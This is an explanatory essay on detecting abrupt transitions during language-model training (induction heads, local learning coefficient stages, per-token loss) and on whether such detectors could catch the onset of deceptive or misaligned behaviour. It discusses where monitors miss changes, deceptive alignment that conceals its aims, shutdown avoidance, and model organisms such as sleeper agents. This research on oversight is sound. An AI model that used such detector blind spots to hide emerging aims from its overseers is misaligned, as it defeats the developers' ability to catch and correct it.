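# Can detectors tuned on known training transitions recognise unfamiliar ones?

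## What a transition detector does and why it is tuned on harmless changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps that gradually lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. A language model has a low loss when it gives high probability to the token (a word or word fragment) that comes next in a text. During training, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Researchers can later load any checkpoint and measure how the model behaved, and how it worked inside, at that point.

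Developers save a model at only some of its training steps, and these saved copies are called checkpoints. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints from a single training run of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists them as the untrained model, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The checkpoints in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) fall at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. These are closer together near the start because behaviour changes fastest there and storing every step would cost too much. Anything that happens between two checkpoints can show up only as a difference between them.

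During training, a model's loss averaged over a large body of text usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities often develop less smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, describes many cases in which performance on one task, or the role of one component, changes sharply within a short part of training. Such a change is called a transition. It may not show up in the average loss, because each ability contributes only a little to the loss and different abilities develop at different times. Most known transitions are benign. For example, a model may learn a grammatical rule without also developing misaligned behaviour (behaviour in pursuit of aims its developers did not intend).

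A transition detector is a procedure that turns measurements on checkpoints into an alarm or no alarm. Researchers have mostly tuned and checked such detectors on benign transitions they already understood. These tests don't establish whether the same detectors would catch the onset of misaligned behaviour, which depends a good deal on how the detectors work.

### Induction heads

The best-known transition produces induction heads, which let a language model continue a repeated sequence. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model early in training doesn't use the earlier A B and predicts the next token from the general frequency of tokens. Later in training, it uses the repetition to predict C.

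Two attention heads work together to help a language model continue repeated text. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the standard design for language models, that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. The first head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer. It uses these records to find where the current token occurred before, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability of that token. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat". This works for any tokens, so researchers test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens.

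*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It gave every attention head a prefix-matching score, the share of its attention that goes where an induction head's should. It also measured how much each model gains from context, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed at that level for the rest of training. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability.) In the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump.

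The change also shows in single words. The researchers compared the models' predictions at the start and end of the window on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. By the end, the models were much better at predicting the last fragment of "The Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

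Coincidence in time does not prove that the heads cause the gain. Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence for small models. When they removed the induction heads from small models built only of attention layers, almost all of the gain from context disappeared. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models acquired an ability they otherwise never develop. For the large models, up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence is mostly correlational and the time resolution is poor. The small models have 200 checkpoints, about 40 of them inside the transition. The large models have about 15, each at double the step number of the one before, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens holds perhaps one or two.

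*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found, in a controlled task, that the loss drops suddenly at the same time as induction circuits form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified transformer that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. Only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence, and the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

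Other work has narrowed the original claim about what induction heads do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, and that these come to dominate learning from a few examples. These findings don't change the date of the transition, which is what a detector's designer needs. Few other transitions have a known date, a known mechanism and a partial theory.

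### Why overseers want an alarm during training

Olsson and colleagues connected abrupt changes during training to safety. If abilities can form abruptly, dangerous behaviour can too, so a good test result on one checkpoint gives limited assurance about a later one.

Overseers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model looks aligned because it is gaming its training to pursue an ulterior goal. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, a proposal addressed to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for catching this early because training against the deception may only make the model better at hiding it. Developers who know which way of building a model leads to deception can still switch to another. The proposal therefore also calls for experiments on precursors, such as a model's attempts to avoid being shut down.

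Developers already monitor training. In a post on safeguards for its Astra models, OpenAI says its frontier reinforcement-learning runs are among the work it has watched most closely, and that it plans to expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. A transition detector would instead track how the model itself changes from one checkpoint to the next.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda from July 2023, sets the everyday goal of detecting when structural changes happen during training, tracing each to a subset of the parameters, and relating it to the rest of the model's structure. Ideally, developers could step in to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort the run. *Developmental Interpretability* describes the aim as "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

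The agenda focuses on transitions partly because "they are easy to find". This argument comes from statistical physics, where certain measurable quantities diverge near a second-order phase transition, which makes the transition hard to miss. An example is the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Singular learning theory, the mathematical theory behind the agenda, provides candidate quantities for neural networks, including the one that researchers now estimate as the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex the model's current solution is.

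The agenda acknowledges a gap in this argument. Physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle, and a training run is one path taken by one network, so it is a conjecture that the sharp changes people observe in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. The agenda also notes that the programme could fail if transitions are too infrequent, with most of the important structure forming gradually, or too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the parameters with no effective way to triage them. "Easy to find" seems fair for transitions that strongly move a quantity somebody is already measuring, but it is much less clear for the rest. Barez and colleagues point out that most transitions are too small to appear in the slope of the loss curve, so a flat slope is no evidence that nothing happened.

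### The parts of a detector

A detector has a signal, a score, a threshold and a calibration set.

- The signal is the quantity it measures at each checkpoint, written $s_t$ for checkpoint $t$. It may be a single number, such as the loss or the LLC, or a long list of numbers.
- The score $d_t$ is a number that the detector computes from the signal. A very simple score is the size of the latest jump, $d_t = |s_t - s_{t-1}|$.
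- The threshold $\tau$ decides the outcome. The alarm sounds if $d_t > \tau$.
- The calibration set consists of the known transitions and quiet periods from which the designers choose $\tau$ and every other setting, such as how much to smooth the signal.

The induction-head figures are enough to sketch a detector. Its signal is the gain from context, and its score is the rise in that gain over one doubling of the training tokens. (Olsson and colleagues defined their window by the slope of the gain.) The score is about 0.25 nats or more across the window. Before the window, the gain itself is below 0.15 nats, so the score must be too. After the window, the score is close to zero. A threshold of 0.2 nats therefore gives one alarm, during the window.

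The designer already knew the answer when choosing the signal, which makes the detector's apparently perfect result less convincing. The result also gives no information about changes that don't affect the gain from context. Olsson and colleagues warn that a lot could be changing inside a model while this gain stays constant.

Detectors differ in what makes the score rise. A *pattern detector* responds to one transition that its designers already understand, so there is no pattern detector for a mechanism that nobody has worked out. The prefix-matching score is an example, since it rises when induction heads form and is not expected to rise otherwise. Barez and colleagues describe a wider family of such measures, which track a mechanism's growth before the behaviour it supports changes. Researchers usually obtain these measures by working out the mechanism at the end of training and then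 computing the measure on earlier checkpoints.

A *change detector* responds to any abrupt change in its signal, whatever the cause. The slope of the loss curve can serve as one. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses another, which tests the model at each checkpoint on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to see whether it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A change-point method then identifies the checkpoint at which this ability shifts. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many training metrics at once and use it to divide the run into phases. Designers of change detectors don't need a theory of the mechanism, only a threshold for how big a jump must be to count, which they take from the calibration set. The alarm doesn't indicate whether the change was dangerous.

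A *novelty detector* scores how far a training run departs from its designers' description of ordinary training, which includes known benign transitions. The formation of induction heads would therefore not raise an alarm, but a change nobody had catalogued would, if it affected the measured signal. This design needs no examples of the danger it is meant to catch, but it will also raise an alarm for every harmless change that is new to it.

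### Why the known examples are mostly harmless

All of these designs depend on known cases, most of which are benign. The 2023 agenda planned to start by assembling a library of transitions and checking its tools against them. Its main examples included induction heads, small "toy" networks that represent more features than they have neurons, and the chess knowledge that the program AlphaZero acquired during training.

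It was sensible to start with known transitions, because calibrating a detector requires independent evidence that a transition happened and when. That evidence usually comes from a mechanism researchers have already analysed. One drawback is that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues note. They also report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

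There is no comparable library of dangerous transitions. Researchers mostly have to create their own by deliberately training misaligned models to study. AXRP's episode *39* (2024), an interview with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, covers two such "model organisms" projects, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow harmful task can also produce broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment, which according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) typically appears only after 75–100% of the task learning. These examples are valuable because the experimenters know what they trained the model on and roughly when the misbehaviour appeared. Nobody knows whether misaligned aims that arose unprompted in a large training run would leave the same traces. Even afterwards, it would be hard to tell when they arose, since a model that conceals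 its aims gives no behavioural sign of when it acquired them.

*Monitoring for deceptive alignment* warns of a related danger, which is overfitting to current ideas of what deception will look like and settling for the examples that are easiest to find. Building a calibration set from model organisms creates this risk.

### Three ways to fail on an unfamiliar change

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous transition or checkpoint that raises no alarm. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm triggered by a benign transition or by noise. How strongly an alarm indicates danger depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of dangerous cases among those the detector evaluates. Designers can use a calibration set of benign transitions to estimate the false-alarm rate for transitions of that sort, but they can't use it to estimate the miss rate because it contains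 no dangerous transitions.

The signal may not move when the change is of a kind the designers never studied. A model could form a new aim while the loss, the gain from context and every other measured quantity continue as before, and then no threshold would catch it. With deceptive alignment, there may be little to measure. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* observes that a model that has never met an opportunity to seize power need not have a plan to do so.

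A detector can also miss a transition when the signal changes but the score computed from it does not. Olsson and colleagues recorded each model's loss on 10,000 separate tokens, then reduced these losses to the two dimensions along which the models varied most. The formation of induction heads appears as a sharp turn in that plane. A change in any of the other directions would alter the losses without moving the model in the plane. A gradual change can also escape detection, because if it spreads over twenty checkpoints, each jump may stay below a threshold that the designers set on a transition lasting two checkpoints.

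If transitions are too frequent, a concern raised in the agenda, whoever answers the alarms may also overlook an important one among many benign ones. Barez and colleagues outline possible responses to an alarm, which are to change the training data or method, or resume from an earlier checkpoint, and then test the model again. No published system does all of this at scale, and each response would be expensive on a large run. A team that has inspected fifty alarms and found only harmless changes will be tempted to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

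## How the local learning coefficient is used to divide training into stages

Of the available signals, the local learning coefficient (LLC) has the strongest case for detecting transitions that nobody anticipated, because researchers compute it from the loss alone, without reference to induction heads or any other mechanism. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to divide two training runs into stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Whether their method would detect an unfamiliar change depends on what the LLC measures and how they checked the stages.

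### The volume of low-loss parameters

Take a model whose training has settled at parameters $w^*$ with loss $\ell(w^*)$. Many nearby settings of the parameters give almost the same loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of those settings whose loss is higher by at most $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) = \int_B \mathbb{1}\{\ell(w) \le \ell(w^*) + \epsilon\}\, dw$$

Here $B$ is a small ball around $w^*$, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. As the allowed loss $\epsilon$ falls towards zero, the volume shrinks too. The LLC, written $\lambda(w^*)$, is the exponent that governs how fast:

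$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda(w^*)} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ have only a minor effect. If we ignore the logarithm, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$.

For example, in a model with one parameter $w$, a loss of $w^2$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its minimum for $w$ between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The volume of this region is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on $w$, the volume doesn't shrink and the LLC is 0. When the loss is a sum of terms like these in different parameters, their LLCs add. A model with $d$ parameters, each with a quadratic effect on the loss, therefore has an LLC of $d/2$, and each parameter that doesn't affect the loss lowers it by 1/2.

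Parameters can also change together without changing the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the low-loss settings form a strip and the LLC is 1/2, although there are two parameters.

This kind of freedom is called degeneracy. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution, which is simpler in this sense. Steepness does not affect the LLC, so $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$. This distinguishes the LLC from measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature.

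### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that Lau and colleagues had introduced:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

The loss on $n$ examples is $\ell_n$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random parameter settings $w$ near the checkpoint $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to

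$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ how strongly they favour settings close to the checkpoint.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws by starting at $w^*$ and taking many small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards $w^*$, and random noise. In a degenerate region, much of the noise moves the parameters in directions that don't raise the loss, so the average loss stays low and so does the estimate.

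Multiplying by $n\beta$ turns this average into an LLC. Along a single quadratic direction, without the pull towards $w^*$, the draws raise the loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, however steep the direction is. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, the correct LLC for that direction. The same calculation gives 1/4 for a quartic direction.

The pull complicates matters. For a quadratic loss, a formula in Ji and colleagues implies that a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

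$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

A direction whose curvature is far below $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds almost nothing to the estimated coefficient. The choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore largely determines which parts of the model's structure can affect the estimate, and an unfamiliar transition confined to very shallow directions could be missed.

Choosing these settings takes some trial and error. Steps that are too large make the estimates explode, and steps that are too small keep them from converging. If $\gamma$ is too low, the sampler can move to a better solution nearby, and the result no longer describes the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work well at the end of training can still fail on earlier checkpoints. For their language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took around 200 hours in total on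 one A100 graphics processor. They also used the same sequence of batches and noise at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates are still stable if localisation is strong enough, but explaining why is an open problem.

### From a curve to stages

The idea of dividing training at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ examples favours the region of parameters with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

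$$F_n = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

Suppose one solution is simple and another is more complex but has a lower loss. When the number of examples $n$ is small, the simple solution has the lower free energy. The complex solution's free energy becomes lower once $n/\log n$ exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If the LLCs differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, this happens at about 9,100 examples. A solution's probability depends exponentially on its free energy, so the switch can be rapid. During the switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises, and the LLC then stays level until the next switch.

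Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy. Their main support for it is earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), in which both kinds of learning went through rapid transitions and the estimated LLC changed suddenly. In larger models they expect more gradual changes, with brief pauses in between. Their rule looks for the pauses:

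1. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint and fit a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve, to smooth out the noise.
2. Calculate the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
3. Mark a stage boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at a peak or a trough.
4. Where the curve only levels off and then continues in the same direction, mark a boundary if the absolute slope reaches a local minimum below a small threshold.

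The logarithm gives each doubling of training time equal weight. This compensates for the LLC changing more slowly as training goes on, as the loss does.

The procedure is automatic once a person has chosen the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use the logarithm, and the threshold. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries are sensitive to all four choices. Someone who expects a particular stage could find settings that show it, and heavier smoothing could erase a short stage that nobody expects. Wide checkpoint spacing can also hide a short stage. One stage that Hoogland and colleagues found lasted from step 6,500 to step 8,500. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as in most of the Pythia run, only two checkpoints would fall inside it.

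The rule also differs from an alarm in two ways. It marks the points where the curve levels off, whereas a change detector usually responds to jumps. It also fits a Gaussian process to the whole curve, so a boundary depends partly on checkpoints saved after it. An overseer watching a run in progress would have to decide whether the curve had levelled off without those later checkpoints.

### What formed in each stage

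Hoogland and colleagues applied the rule to two transformers. The language model (LM) had two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and it learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The linear regression model (LR) had about 50,000 parameters. Each input was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model had to predict the next value by working out the rule from the earlier pairs.

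The rule gave five stages for each model:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and gains more from context |
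| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; the LLC falls |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to get worse on them; the LLC falls |
| LR5 | 320,000 onwards | None |

They established these changes with separate measurements. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with how often each token follows another in the training data. The match was closest near the end of the stage, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for that strategy. By then the model had improved at completing words such as "tell" and "struggle" from their first fragment. In LM2 it improved on words that split into several fragments, such as "Linux" and "Python". Removing the information about token positions made no difference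 before LM2 but hurt its performance afterwards.

Induction heads formed over two stages, LM3 and LM4. The heads that copy the previous token started to specialise during LM3, and the induction heads that rely on them followed during LM4. Average loss changed only slightly during LM3, so this division would be hard to find from the loss.

The theory doesn't readily explain the falls in the LLC, because the typical Bayesian transition raises it. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full account of these stages is still missing. For the regression model, they suggest that the LLC may have fallen because many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during LR3 and LR4, so the output stopped depending on a large number of other parameters.

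LR3 and LR4 are also the closest these experiments come to a harmful change. The model kept improving on typical inputs while it became less reliable on unusual ones, so a test on ordinary data would have shown only improvement. The LLC did change, but it fell, so a detector looking for rising complexity would have missed it.

The stages were fairly reproducible when Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. The first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run. The rule split LM5 in two in three of the five language-model runs, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers draw no conclusion from the split. For the regression model, Hessian-based statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

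### What the match with known structures supports

Eight of the ten stages coincided with an identifiable change. This is good evidence that a stage in the LLC curve usually corresponds to a meaningful change. A detector for unfamiliar transitions needs important changes to usually produce a stage, and this result is much weaker evidence for that.

Most of the metrics used to check the language model's stages measure structures that researchers already knew about, such as pairs of tokens, common sequences and the two kinds of head in an induction circuit. They can confirm that some known changes appear in the LLC curve, but the comparison would have missed any change that nobody had a metric for, whether or not it affected the LLC. Perhaps nothing important happened in stages LM5 and LR5, or perhaps something happened that none of the metrics measured.

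The match between stages and changes also calls for caution, because the stages cover the whole of training and any change must fall inside one of them. Only a match between a stage boundary and the start or end of a change counts as evidence. Some of these matches are close, such as the one near the boundary between LM1 and LM2, where predictions based on single tokens peaked and the model began to use token positions at about the same point. Others are looser. The previous-token heads kept strengthening through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads of the future induction circuit had begun to work together in LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues say only that stages and changes "roughly coincided". Their check with five seeds concerns the boundaries and doesn't retest whether they match the changes.

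They also acknowledge that their metrics and the LLC curve may both have missed some developments. They expect only certain "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of learning from context, to affect the LLC enough to show up between plateaus. It's not obvious whether the onset of misaligned behaviour would be macroscopic. It might well be if a new aim reorganised much of the model, but it might not be if the aim reused existing abilities and changed only when the model applied them.

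They argue for the LLC by comparing it with progress measures, which are metrics designed for one particular setting. Barak and colleagues derived some in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues built others in 2023 from a mechanistic analysis of similar models. Both progress measures and the LLC can reveal developments that the loss does not show, but only the LLC does so without a mechanistic understanding in advance. The LLC is therefore suited to a change detector, whereas progress measures belong in a pattern detector.

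The LLC has the advantage of requiring no prior knowledge of a mechanism, but this does not mean it responds to every mechanism. The experiments mostly tested it on mechanisms that researchers already understood. Someone must still interpret any change it reveals.

### Refined LLCs for parts of a model

A single LLC describes the whole model on all its training data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two variants. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the others fixed. The data-refined LLC replaces the training data with another set of texts, such as computer code. The two can be combined by restricting the estimator's random steps to the chosen component and calculating the loss on the chosen texts.

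Wang and colleagues applied both to the same type of two-layer language model. The curves for the different heads looked similar early in training and diverged later. When an automatic clustering method grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. Heads with a simple job, such as induction heads, ended with low values, while heads that memorised many "multigrams" (common sets of three or four tokens, not always adjacent) ended with high ones.

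The model had two induction heads with almost identical weight-refined LLCs at the end of training. When measured on computer code, one head's LLC was clearly higher than the other's, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions suffered most. Removing the head with the higher LLC on code mainly damaged predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with that specialisation.

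To see when the model moved beyond simple multigrams, they also measured the local learning coefficient of its heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only those. Around LM3, these curves began to separate from the curves for ordinary text. The coefficient dropped unexpectedly far in some first-layer heads that still seemed to handle multigrams. They investigated this drop with other techniques and identified a multigram circuit that nobody had described before.

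This is better evidence about detecting unfamiliar changes than the original stages provide, because the signal led the researchers to the mechanism. But it is a single case in a small model, and they found it by comparing curves they had chosen with a hypothesis in mind, not by using an automatic detection rule.

The refined LLC gives an overseer many signals instead of one, so a change in one head that barely affects the total can stand out in that head's own curve. Refining by data is harder to use on an unknown danger, because someone must first guess which texts would bring it out. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate for transformers, because nobody knows the true LLCs. They are more confident in the order of the estimates, and think that a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true LLC too.

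### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in the later paper *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, tracked the LLC while training a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of numbers. The LLC rose while the model learned to sort, stayed level while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers, and fell when the heads divided the range between them. Unlike the fall in LM3, this one has a plausible mechanism. To mark the start of the last stage, they used the combined rank of the matrices that describe what the heads do instead of the LLC.

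In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between a model's average reward and the best it could earn. They tested this in a small grid where a "mouse" must find cheese that is often, but not always, in the top-left corner.

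Training typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top-left corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues identified these phases without using the LLC, by measuring how far the mouse's choices were from each strategy across all 14,520 possible situations. In 25 models, the average LLC was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues chose training conditions that made both transitions likely, so the result doesn't show how often the LLC rises in such clear steps.

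Had training stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have been left with a misaligned aim, pursuing the corner when its designer wanted it to pursue the cheese. The LLC jumped when the mouse became better at reaching the corner, and it jumped again when the mouse abandoned the corner for the cheese. An overseer who saw only these jumps could tell that the policy had changed, but not whether it had improved. During the third phase the LLC also drifted down while the behaviour stayed almost the same, so the LLC can change without a new behaviour appearing.

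The same theory implies that a low LLC, which indicates a simple solution, is not evidence of safety. Limited training can select a misaligned policy over an aligned one if the misaligned policy is sufficiently simpler and its regret is only a little higher.

The largest models with published LLC estimates are about two thousand times the size of the original language model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC across training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues also cite work that applied the LLC or closely related methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.)

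Nobody knows the true LLC of such a large network, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with how well each checkpoint could be compressed. They rounded its parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. The theory predicts that a model with a higher LLC will need more possible values. Over a large range of checkpoints, the relationship between estimated LLC and compressibility was close to linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although the fit excludes some checkpoints. This supports the LLC as a measure of complexity at that scale, but it doesn't test whether plateaus in the curve separate meaningful stages. Urdshals and colleagues also say that their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

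Related research studies susceptibilities, which measure how a component's local geometry responds to a slight change in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found clusters that correspond to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to conventions in mathematics and code. These clusters offer a way to interpret what a model has learned, which the LLC does not provide.

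Ji and colleagues provide the most direct check in a large language model, with mixed results. They studied all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on a task that requires closing nested brackets in the right order. They first identified the components responsible using interventions alone. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and other components, and compared changes in that geometry with changes in each component's importance to the task. For a measure of average steepness, the median correlation between adjacent checkpoints was 0.51, but this came largely from a trend shared across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track a component's growth after it had become part of the circuit.

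Ji and colleagues also question the usual sampler. With standard localisation at this scale, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When localisation was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended almost entirely on the pull towards $w^*$ and hardly at all on the loss. They avoided the problem by varying one component at a time and keeping only draws that preserved the predictions. Pythia-1B learned the bracket task gradually and only in part, so the experiment does not show how well the LLC would mark a sudden change in a model of that size.

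## Changes that leave the signal unmoved

Researchers calculate both the loss and the LLC from an average over a sample of inputs. A change in the model may not show up in such a signal if it affects few inputs, overlaps in time with many other changes, affects only inputs missing from the sample, or happens gradually. A finer signal can sometimes reveal such a change.

### A change that affects few inputs

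Suppose a model acquires a mechanism that saves 2 nats on one token in a million and makes no difference elsewhere. For the affected token this is a large improvement, because its probability rises about sevenfold. The mean loss falls by only

$$2 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000002 \text{ nats}.$$

If we assume that the mean loss ordinarily fluctuates by 0.001 nats between checkpoints, the fluctuation is 500 times larger than the fall. A mechanism that reduced the loss by the same amount on each token it affected would have to affect one token in 2,000 to match this. Measuring on more text helps only if the fluctuation comes from the choice of text rather than from real changes in the model's average performance.

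In theory the LLC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on steepness, so a parameter with a quadratic effect on one rare token still adds 1/2. But very shallow directions add almost nothing to the estimated LLC. Suppose a direction would add about 0.45 to the estimate if it affected every token. If it affects only one token in a million, the curvature of the mean loss is a million times smaller, and the direction adds about 0.000005 by the formula from Ji and colleagues.

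Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, document a real change that the mean loss did not show. They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that contain one name once and another twice, and compared the probabilities of the two names as the next word. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the right answer is Mary, the name that occurs once. Accuracy starts near 50%, which is chance level. In Pythia-160M it drops to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later climbs almost to 100%. Meanwhile, the loss on a fixed sample of the Pile falls steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other runs with different seeds, data orders or starting parameters, where the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%.

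Two mechanisms that develop at different times explain the dip. Early in training, some attention heads copy the repeated name towards the output. Another head lowers that name's probability in the finished model, but at the bottom of the dip it still directs less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' outputs with averages from other prompts, the model's preference shifted back towards the right name. Someone who analysed only the finished model would have no reason to suspect the earlier stage.

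The change is benign, but it shows that a model can become worse than chance at a task while its loss keeps improving, which would worry an overseer. Sentences like these are presumably rare in ordinary text, so errors on them barely affect the mean loss. The researchers found the dip because they already had a test for this task.

### Many changes at the same time

Abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve if they happen at different times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped within a limited part of training, and then levelled off. They described the loss on token $i$ at step $t$ with an S-shaped curve:

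$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t - \tau_i))\right]$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\tau_i$ is its midpoint and $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness. (This $\lambda_i$ is unrelated to the LLC.) The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

The researchers then rebuilt the slope of the mean loss from the midpoints alone, giving every token's drop the same average shape, and the result closely matched the real slope. The mean loss therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the model is learning at a given time, and very little on which tokens they are. The researchers also found similar results when they compared models of different sizes, up to 6 billion parameters, and different amounts of training data, although these comparisons were between runs, not within one.

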